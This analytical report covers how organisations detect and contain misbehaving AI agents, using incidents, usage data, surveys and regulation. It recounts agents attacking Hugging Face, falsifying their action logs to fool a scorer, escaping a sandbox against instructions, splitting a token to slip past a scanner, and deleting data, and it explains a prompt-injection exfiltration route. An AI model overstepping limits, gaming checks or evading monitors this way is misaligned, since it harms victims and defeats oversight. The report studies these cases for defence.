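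The agents' activity fell sharply early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face cut them off, because many runs ended at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the runs ended. The attack might have gone further if they had continued, so a similar attack might do more harm in two and a half days than this one did.

Investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that they were trying to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got them.

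That belief led some agents to tamper with the log of their own actions so that it showed one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. The cases they saw were small tests, and the steps to set up the trick were visible in the transcripts. The AI models the researchers used to search the transcripts missed some tampering, so the true share is probably higher.

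OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the researchers, unless the two accounts refer to different logs. Either way, the transcripts alone were not fully reliable.

The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with the researchers, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The researchers took no payment, but their analysis used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The dates when OpenAI noticed and stopped the activity therefore come from OpenAI alone, except where Hugging Face's records support them.

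### What OpenAI's later tests can show

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether the protections on its public products would have helped. It reports three encouraging results:

- A reviewing model that checks an agent's riskier tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it was tested on.
- Agents were less than a hundredth as likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the software and instructions of OpenAI's coding product.
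- The monitor of agents' reasoning that OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI calls the first two results preliminary, and it obtained all three with hindsight. It does not report how many runs it used for the first, or how often the reviewer would have flagged harmless actions. It had also used behaviour from this incident to improve its search methods, so the results may not hold for new attacks.

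A monitor would only need to flag most of an agent's dangerous actions, since one alert is enough to bring in a responder. A gate has to catch more of them, because a persistent agent can keep trying until one gets through. The hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when agents can recruit each other. If 700 agents would have attacked without it, about seven still would. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others, although agents with better instructions might also have been less willing to join.

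The third result is the most relevant to detection delay, but it doesn't show what the security team would have done with the alert. Staff received an alert on 27 June, traced it to the right agents and let them continue, so OpenAI's new rule on responding to alerts may matter more than the monitor. Under the rule, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The teams that get the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

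Staff who are unsure would now have to stop the agents, whereas in June they could let them run. At the pace of 11 July, the agents could still take about 320 actions in an hour, far fewer than they took in two and a half days. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, which probably matter little in a research test but could matter a lot for an agent that serves customers.

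### Other incidents

Few other incidents have a timeline this detailed. In this table, "unknown" marks a missing time needed to calculate the detection delay or containment time.

| Incident | Start | Noticed | Stopped | Others told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, as handled by Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | 13 July | Public, 16 July |
| The same intrusion, as handled by OpenAI | 11 July 2026 | 19 July | From 19 July; last model version on 29 July | Hugging Face, 20 July; public, 21 July |
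| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | US government, 10 September |
| Meta's internal agent | March 2026 | Unknown | After two hours | Unknown |
| Anthropic's test breaches | April 2026 at the earliest | Unknown | Unknown | Public, 30 July |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September 2026 | Unknown | Time unknown | Public, by 25 September |

The incident involving a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, began 84 days before the US government heard about it. That figure can't be used as a detection delay, because the agent may have stopped within minutes and the remaining time may have been spent noticing the incident, investigating it or deciding whom to tell. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's tests, in which its models broke into real organisations because of mistakes in the test setup.

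Late disclosure can itself cause harm, because a system's owner cannot revoke stolen credentials or look for anything an agent left behind until they know it got in. In the Hugging Face case, the victim found the intrusion independently, but an organisation with weaker monitoring might have depended on OpenAI to report it.

Meta's two hours look short beside these figures, but without the time of the first alert, we can't tell whether Meta was slow to detect the problem and quick to stop it, or the reverse. OpenAI seems to have responded faster in September than in July. It reported that it had stopped a training run after an agent got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this event within five days, compared with ten for the Hugging Face intrusion. One quick disclosure is not enough to show that the new procedures work, especially as the September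 event was much smaller.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, but its access token, meant for managing web domains, also allowed it to delete production data. No on-call team could have responded in time. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and a separate backup would have limited the loss.

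In another case, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. The system logged the export only after the data had left, so containment time made no difference, as in the example of the customer table sent in one message.

Even a person who is watching an agent may be unable to stop it. A director at Meta saw an agent start deleting her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going. By the time she got to her computer and ended the process, more than 200 emails were gone. She detected the problem almost immediately, so almost all the harm occurred during containment. A stop button that worked from her phone would have saved most of the emails.

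Published durations can also measure recovery time rather than how long the agent acted. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon inherited an engineer's access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve production changes. It decided to delete and recreate a system, and an AWS service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. The deletion may have taken a tiny part of that time, and stopping the agent an hour into the outage would probably not have restored anything.

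### How often there was no time to intervene

Wang and colleagues collected these cases for a study of 695 incidents from two public databases. They assigned each incident to one or more of 12 failure types. In 60 incidents (9%), someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect, which they call "no timely intervention".

The 9% is a share of incidents, so it doesn't measure what share of agents, tasks or actions fail in this way. It also leaves out two other ways monitoring and containment can fail. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 42, someone tried and failed to stop the system or hand control to a person.

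These counts can overlap because one incident may belong to several types. People noticed too late, had no time or could not stop the system in between 152 (22%) and 254 (37%) of the recorded incidents. The lower figure assumes the counts overlap as much as possible, and the higher one assumes they do not overlap at all. Both are well above the 9% for lack of time alone.

Many of the 695 cases did not involve agents in the sense used here. Wang and colleagues included chatbots and voice assistants, and classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person was involved at each step. One of these, a phone notification that announced the winner of a darts final before the match was played, was counted as "no timely intervention". The other 242 incidents, in which the system took the lead, are closer to this report's examples. This high-autonomy group includes 54 of the 60 cases with no timely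 intervention. Such cases make up 22% of the high-autonomy group and about 1% of the low-autonomy group.

That contrast fits the idea that more autonomous systems leave people less time to react. But Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences, because the databases contain only what someone chose to report. Journalists may be much more interested in an agent that wipes a database in nine seconds than in one that a user stopped in time.

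The collection also omits some public incidents. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 database entries that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the relevant ones in the two databases.

The databases also miss cases. In a sample of entries with "agent" in the title, one database had 20 incidents and the other had 16, and six appeared in both. If the two had collected incidents independently, this overlap would imply about 53 such incidents in total (20 × 16 ÷ 6). Together they had 30. The real total is probably higher than 53, because both databases rely on media reports and so tend to find the same well-known cases.

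### What public cases cannot show

Public cases can't establish how quickly organisations usually stop their agents, because slowly contained incidents may be more likely to become public. Suppose companies contain 900 of 1,000 agent incidents within minutes and the other 100 slowly. If 2% of the quickly contained incidents and half of the slow ones become public, the public will see 18 quick responses and 50 slow ones. Nearly three-quarters of the known cases would be slow, compared with a tenth of all cases.

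The bias can also run the other way, because incidents that nobody detects have the longest detection delays and don't appear in any database. Hugging Face found the July intrusion partly because it had good records and a system for sorting its alerts. If the agents had chosen a less careful target, the attack might have become public much later or not at all. Without knowing how many incidents with short and long detection delays go unreported, we can't tell whether the public cases make companies look slower or faster than they are.

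The Hugging Face intrusion is a single well-documented case. It proves that agents can keep acting for weeks after people first notice a problem, and it shows what took up that time. It can't show that a particular change would have prevented the attack, because nobody can know what would have happened in July after a different decision on 27 June. The case is also unusual because OpenAI was testing highly capable models on attack skills with safeguards reduced, and the model mainly responsible was one that it had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. A company that uses an ordinary agent to answer its mail is dealing with a less capable model, but it may also have less monitoring and fewer security staff than OpenAI.

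Better investigations could answer some of the remaining questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs taught the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, so it also suggests narrower investigations so that the basic facts could be published sooner. The most useful facts for judging containment would be the times of the first harmful action, the first alert, the decision to stop the agent and its last action.

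## Deployed systems and surveys: how much organisations see and stop

Incident databases leave out cases where an agent does its job or somebody stops it in time. Developers' usage data and company surveys cover those cases, but most of this evidence comes from businesses that sell agents or tools for monitoring them.

### What agents can do and what they do

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write that the share of "action" tools agents use, such as those that edit files or send emails, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein (2026) reports the same figures in *How are AI agents used?*. Stein collected 177,436 tools from public servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and used a language model to sort them into those that read data, analyse it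 or act.

These percentages are shares of downloads, not of tool calls. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a developer installs a browser server with two tools that read pages and eight that click and type, that counts as two uses for reading and eight for acting, even if the agent only reads. When each published tool counts once, only 36% are action tools. Stein also cautions that the downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out. Developers seem to be giving agents more power to change things, but these figures don't show that 65% of agents' tool calls are actions.

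Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. These are harder to restrict than tools with a single use. A company can withhold a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, but withholding a browser tool to stop an agent from downloading malware would also stop it from downloading files it needs.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, but Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Anthropic also could not tell whether some actions were real or part of a test.

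If the 0.8% figure is roughly right, human approval of irreversible actions may be practical. An organisation whose agents take a million actions a day would have 8,000 to approve. At one minute each, that would take about 17 people, compared with more than 2,000 to approve every action. However, nearly half the tool calls came from software engineering, where an agent may make hundreds of small edits. The customer-mail agent described earlier makes only four tool calls per task, and the last sends an email that nobody can take back, so 25% of its calls are irreversible.

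Anthropic cannot reliably link its customers' separate requests into sessions, so it can judge single tool calls but may miss harm that is visible only across several. The company running the agent therefore has to watch for that harm itself.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who have run 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

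That may be right, but most interruptions do not prevent harm. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. The interruption rate also cannot measure how many harmful actions users missed.

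The median turn lasts 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch easily. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Few people are likely to watch a screen attentively for that long.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than users interrupt it. Asking helps when a person answers, but in AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission and then sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

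### What approval catches

Anthropic has also measured how well people review individual commands. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). Auto mode, the model reviewer described earlier, blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

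Adding a person to auto mode would have helped very little. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If the testers and auto mode made their mistakes independently, we would expect about 16 refusals. Together they would still have missed 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for auto mode alone.

Developers might be more careful with their own code than these testers were in an artificial environment. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain the decline over a session. Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but he points to the 11% that auto mode missed and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

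According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed approval requests altogether or told it not to ask again about a shell command. A company that relies on human approval should therefore check whether its staff have left it switched on.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures exclude harm in sessions that the system did not flag. Users also choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

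A high number of blocks also doesn't prove that a reviewer is useful. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at the false positive rate of 0.4% per action given earlier, independent mistakes alone would cause at least one block in about 10% of 26-action sessions.

### Monitoring whole runs at OpenAI

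OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company let some staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

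In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the model seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can easily resume it after a false alarm. However, the user may resume too readily because they want the task finished.

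Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI reported no detection or false positive rate, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck, although only that one machine could have been affected. A company judging what a monitor missed should also consider what would have happened if the action had worked.

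On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. The same day, it found that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a research test. The two findings are compatible because a clean record covers only monitored systems, and OpenAI was monitoring research tests much less closely than staff use.

### The cost of monitoring

Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic has cut the computing overhead of its "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's outputs for policy violations, from 23% to about 1%. Anthropic did this by running a light check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on what the light check flags. The figure of over 20% that Srikumar and Nguyen also give is therefore out of date.

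Running the full analysis only on traffic that a light check flags reduces overhead, but by how much depends on the share flagged. Suppose the light check adds 0.5% overhead and the full analysis adds 23% wherever it runs. If 2% of traffic gets the full analysis, the total overhead is about 1%, but if 30% does, the total is 7.4%. The light check also limits detection, because anything it fails to flag never reaches the full analysis.

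Checking text for forbidden content is a different job from judging whether a tool call is harmful, so the 1% overhead can't be taken as the overhead of monitoring an agent. Anthropic says only that auto mode's reviewer uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call. OpenAI has given no figure either, though thezvi quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that it shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems.

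Monitoring whole runs can take far more computation than monitoring single steps. A monitor that rereads the entire history after each step reads 500,500 steps in total over a 1,000-step run. Developers can reduce this by storing earlier results or giving the monitor a summary, but a summary might leave out an important step.

Staffing is another large cost. Srikumar and Nguyen note that security analysts already receive thousands of alerts a day, and that 71% experience burnout. Reviewing an agent can also take specialist knowledge. For example, if a bank's agent turns down a new client, someone has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

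They sensibly propose monitoring agents according to risk, with much closer attention to one that checks loan applications than to one that summarises meetings. They also cite network security, where companies learned to log a sample of traffic, such as one packet in a thousand. Sampling works for spotting large changes in volume, but it would be a poor way to monitor a high-risk agent. If the agent sent out the whole customer table in one upload, logging one action in a thousand would have a 99.9% chance of missing it.

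### What alert counts measure

Codenotary, which sells a monitoring platform, says about 7% of the 3 million agent interactions it monitors each day trigger an alert. Techzine reports this as about 210,000 "potentially unsafe or non-compliant" events a day. But the alert categories range from exposed passwords to abnormal retries and excessive token use, so an alert might mean a stolen credential or only a task that used too many tokens.

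Readers can infer little about harm from the number without knowing how many alerts were correct. As in the earlier base-rate example, false alarms can greatly outnumber correct alerts even when the monitor is accurate. People probably don't check most of the alerts either, since at five minutes each, 210,000 alerts would take nearly 2,200 people a full eight-hour shift.

Alert counts also leave out the harmful interactions that the monitor missed. Codenotary could estimate how many there are by having people review a random sample of interactions without alerts, but the sample would need to be large. If reviewers found nothing harmful in 1,000 interactions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be more than 8,000 of the 2.79 million interactions without alerts each day.

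Trends in alerts have a similar problem. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites the security company CrowdStrike as reporting that detections of risky behaviour are growing 2.5 times as fast among agents as among humans. Agents may be getting riskier, but the growth could also come from companies running more agents or getting better at detecting what they do.

### How quickly organisations say they can stop an agent

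Companies that sell security products paid for most of the surveys. IT Brew reports on one by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten IT leaders surveyed believed they could find rogue agents, but only 26% expected to be able to gauge the impact within minutes. These answers are compatible, because finding an agent eventually is much easier than quickly working out what it has done. The article doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions.

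The most independent large survey is by ISACA, a professional association for people in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy. More than 3,400 people responded, and the first results appeared in *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026). ISACA sells AI courses and certificates, so it has some interest in showing a need for training.

Two vendor surveys asked similar questions. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that the research firm EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents. Okta, which sells identity management, published its survey of security chiefs in *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026).

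| Survey | What it asked about | Fast | Slower | Unable or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | Halting an AI system after a security incident | 32% within 60 minutes | 7% over 60 minutes | 56% don't know |
| Infosecurity Magazine, on EMA's survey | Detecting and containing an out-of-scope action | 32% within minutes | 55% within hours | Not reported |
| Okta | Revoking a rogue agent's access | 26% within minutes | 55% within hours | 5% cannot identify or stop one |

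The fast answers cover different intervals, although they look alike. EMA included detection, whereas ISACA asked only about halting the system, and about AI systems in general. Even an hour could be too long, since the mail agent that sends out one customer record per second would send 3,600 in that time.

Many of ISACA's respondents work in audit or privacy and might never have to stop an AI system, so the 56% figure does not measure how many organisations are unable to do so. It is more worrying that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting AI down (ISACA, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026), because someone who discovers a misbehaving agent at least needs to know whom to call.

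ISACA reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation has such a process and tests it regularly, but 32% said they could halt a system within an hour. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least five in eight of the 32% had no regularly tested process.

### Confidence and practice

TechInformed reports that in EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said that new agents receive just the access their task requires. So at least 61% were confident even though they didn't limit new agents' access in this way. Some may have believed that broad access was necessary, but others probably hadn't checked.

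Confidence also depends on whom a survey asks. WitnessAI, an AI security company, paid for the Harris Poll of 300 senior decision-makers behind its *2026 Enterprise AI Risk Survey* (2026). Among top executives, 68% had full confidence in their visibility into AI tools and agents, compared with 46% of the vice presidents deploying them.

Asking what an organisation has in place is more useful. WitnessAI reports that, in the same survey, 49% of organisations with deployed agents had continuous monitoring and 12% had minimal or no oversight. In EMA's survey, 34% checked authorisation when an agent attempted a specific action, which is what a gate does, and 47% had no automated central inventory of their agents. An organisation without an inventory may report continuous monitoring in good faith while some of its agents run unmonitored.

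Stein cites a survey in which 68% of people who build and deploy agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. This limits how long an agent can go wrong unnoticed, regardless of how well its operators think they monitor it.

Even factual survey answers cover only what respondents have discovered. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 82% of organisations had discovered AI agents they hadn't known about. The Paypers reports that Token Security, an American company, commissioned the survey. An organisation that never searched for unknown agents could truthfully say it had found none, and so look safer than one that searched thoroughly. Similarly, only 3.5% of the organisations in EMA's survey usually learned of out-of-scope behaviour first from a customer or partner, but some of the others may have had failures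 that neither they nor their customers noticed.

An organisation can replace some of this guesswork with drills. It could have a test agent attempt a harmless but forbidden action at a time the responders don't know, and record how long detection and containment take. Ten successful drills would be much better evidence than a confident survey answer, though an organisation that fails a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. Some drills should take place at night and on weekends, when fewer people are available to respond.

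## What laws and official guidance require

The EU AI Act will require some companies to log what their agents do, oversee them and be able to stop them. These duties cover only certain uses, and the first take effect in December 2027. Most other official texts on agents are advice, though some of that advice is more specific than the Act.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. The duties on logging, oversight and incident reports apply to "high-risk" systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is for, not on how independently it works. An agent can qualify in two ways:

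- It does sensitive work that the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants, judging whether a person deserves credit or marking exams. The duties apply from 2 December 2027.
- It is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. A lift is an example. The duties apply from 2 August 2028.

The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

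An agent that does listed work can still fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. An agent that converts CVs to a standard format would probably qualify for this exception, but one that ranks applicants would not. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

The customer-mail agent and the invoice agent are probably both outside the category, even though the first could leak a whole customer table. Other laws still apply to them. Under the EU's data protection regulation, the company would normally have to notify the authorities within 72 hours of discovering such a leak.

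### Logs, oversight and the ability to stop

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. An employer that builds its own hiring agent is both. An employer can also become the provider by using a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants, because that changes the assistant's intended purpose.

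| Article | Who must act | Duty | For a hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs relevant events automatically throughout its life | The agent records each ranking it produces |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | A recruiter can reverse a rejection or halt the agent |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | The software company stores the logs on its servers |
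| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it may pose a risk | The employer names a trained recruiter with authority to intervene |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale | The software company checks whether shortlists favour one group |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority | The software company reports unlawful discrimination |

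Large companies that breach the main provider or deployer duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For most systems, Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but it doesn't list the fields they must contain. A provider could therefore claim that a log complies even if it omits the credential the agent used or the step that supplied its data, and an investigator might later need both. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format that would at least record which model the agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. They also point out that the records of one task may be spread across several companies that don't share them. Articles 19 and 26 don't solve this, because they only require each party to keep the logs under its own control.

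Six months of logs may also be too little to reveal slow harm such as biased hiring. The Act sets six months as a minimum and also requires a retention period suited to the system's purpose, so a careful provider would keep hiring logs for longer, though data protection law may limit how long.

Article 14 calls for a stop button or a similar procedure that stops the system in a safe state. The safe state matters for agents because stopping one can leave work half-finished. The article sets no time limit. A procedure that takes four hours might satisfy it for an agent that ranks applicants once a week, but would be useless for one that rejects a thousand an hour.

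### How soon a provider must report

Article 73 does set time limits, but for reporting. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or probably did, and no later than:

- 2 days after becoming aware of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or of a breach that harms people across several EU countries
- 10 days after becoming aware of a death
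- 15 days after becoming aware of any other serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

The provider can send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

The reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. If a hiring agent discriminates for a year before anyone notices, its provider can still report on time. The deadlines therefore don't directly limit how long a company takes to detect or contain an incident, and a company with poor monitoring may have fewer incidents to report than one with good monitoring. The monitoring duties in Articles 26 and 72 have to counteract this.

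Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later finding about the cause of the incident. Cutting off an agent's network access before informing them should be allowed, but retraining the model might not be.

The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, expects the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting and disclosure of AI incidents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Such a rule could affect many cases, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

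### What security agencies advise

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 2026). They recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the customer-mail agent and the hiring agents that the EU will allow under conditions. In its summary, the NSA recommends introducing agents in stages, with explicit accountability, rigorous monitoring and human oversight.

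The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) joined in that advice and added its own in August, after several incidents in which agents overstepped. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough" (NCSC statement, 2026). The August advice is not binding, and formal guidance will eventually replace it (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

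The NCSC is much more specific than the Act about what to record. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* says organisations should be able to analyse an agent's activity in near real time and afterwards. They should make the logs impossible to alter where they can, and they need the agent's transcripts as well as access logs, proxy activity and network traffic from its sandbox. These records are largely the independent ones that revealed altered harness logs in the experiments described earlier.

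Each agent should have its own identity, distinct from any human user's, with only the permissions its task requires and credentials that expire as soon as practical. The NCSC also suggests a proxy that adds the credential to a request after the request leaves the agent. The agent can then use a payments database, for example, without holding a password it could copy into a message, though it can still misuse whatever access the proxy gives it.

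Outsiders should be able to recognise an agent's activity too. A company could run its agents from internet addresses that anyone can trace back to it, or add identifying information to the messages its agents send. This would help someone harmed by an agent's mistake contact the right company. It would help less if the agent sent its requests through other people's machines, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

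For network access, the NCSC describes four levels, which Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only approved destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It has no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

Heaton explains that these levels matter even for an agent that can only read, because a hostile web page can contain instructions to put private data into the next web address the agent visits. If the agent follows them, the owner of that address receives the data. Heaton thinks level 2 closes this route, and it does for web addresses. The customer-mail agent also needs a gate that checks the recipient, because it must have access to the company's mail server, which will forward a message to almost anyone. Where a list of destinations is too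 crude, the NCSC recommends a proxy that can interpret the type of traffic and holds unusual requests for approval.

The NCSC wants a named person or group to be responsible for each agent's activity, and wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately. It recognises that, besides ending the agent's process, operators may have to restrict its network access and cut its connection to the model. Cutting only the model connection would not stop a script the agent had already started.

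As a low-cost measure, the guidance suggests that organisations run agents only during office hours at first, when more people are watching, and allow night and weekend work only after the controls have proved effective.

### No agreed standard for monitoring

There is no official American standard for following all this advice. In March 2026, NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of open problems based on three workshops and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether its service stays reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its legal compliance and its large-scale effects on people.

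Rao and colleagues set no requirements. They found that methods and terminology were still immature, and that experts had not settled how often to monitor or how much to automate. They also define monitoring broadly enough to include a one-time field study, so a company could monitor its agents in NIST's sense without being able to notice a misbehaving one in time to stop it. A separate memorandum from the White House budget office sets requirements for continuous monitoring by US federal agencies.

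NIST's work on agent identity is at an even earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a concept paper asking for comments on how to apply existing identity standards to agents, so for now companies that want technical detail have to rely on drafts such as the one by Kasselman and colleagues.

### Minutes and milliseconds

In September 2026, the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, and AWS published more concrete guidance for organisations that run or are building agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that the guidance introduces a measure called "attack surface minutes", which is how long a vulnerability stays exploitable before controls contain it.

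This differs from detection delay and containment time because it starts before anything harmful happens. Suppose a company mistakenly gives its mail agent access to every customer record at 9:00 on Monday. An attacker uses a hostile email to exploit the mistake at 10:00 on Wednesday, and an engineer contains the agent at 10:10. The vulnerability was open for 49 hours and 10 minutes, and the harm occurred in the last ten minutes.

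Help Net Security notes that the metric is in minutes while agents act in milliseconds, which suggests that containment has to get much faster. The mismatch is a real problem but a smaller one than it sounds, because attackers have to find a vulnerability before they can use it, and closing it within minutes or hours can prevent an attack. If hostile emails arrive at random about once a week, the chance that at least one arrives during a mistake that lasts 49 hours is about 25%. If someone corrects the mistake within an hour, the chance is about 0.6%.

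Once an attack has begun, how fast a response must be depends on what the agent does. Breaking into a network takes many steps, so a response within minutes can prevent a lot of harm. But a script that makes a change every 10 milliseconds would make 6,000 changes in a minute, and only a gate can stop it in time.

The SANS and AWS paper recommends a default-deny policy for tool calls and calls it the most critical pattern for securing agents. A policy engine should check what each call touches and what would happen if it went wrong. High-impact actions should go to a person however confident the system is, while low-impact actions can run unattended if confidence is high.

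The AgentDojo and guardscope experiments only partly support this priority, because some attacks need only the tools the task requires, and controls on tool calls don't cover what programs do once they are running. A company that follows the advice therefore also has to restrict what those programs can reach.

Unlike anomaly detection, default-deny works from the first day. The guidance advises collecting at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection rules, beginning with the riskiest agents. Those agents then run for a month with untuned rules, so the NCSC's advice to start in office hours would be especially useful for them. Thirty days may also be too short, since a task that an agent does once a quarter has only about a one-in-three chance of falling within the period. Anything the agent was already doing wrong will become part of the baseline and look normal.

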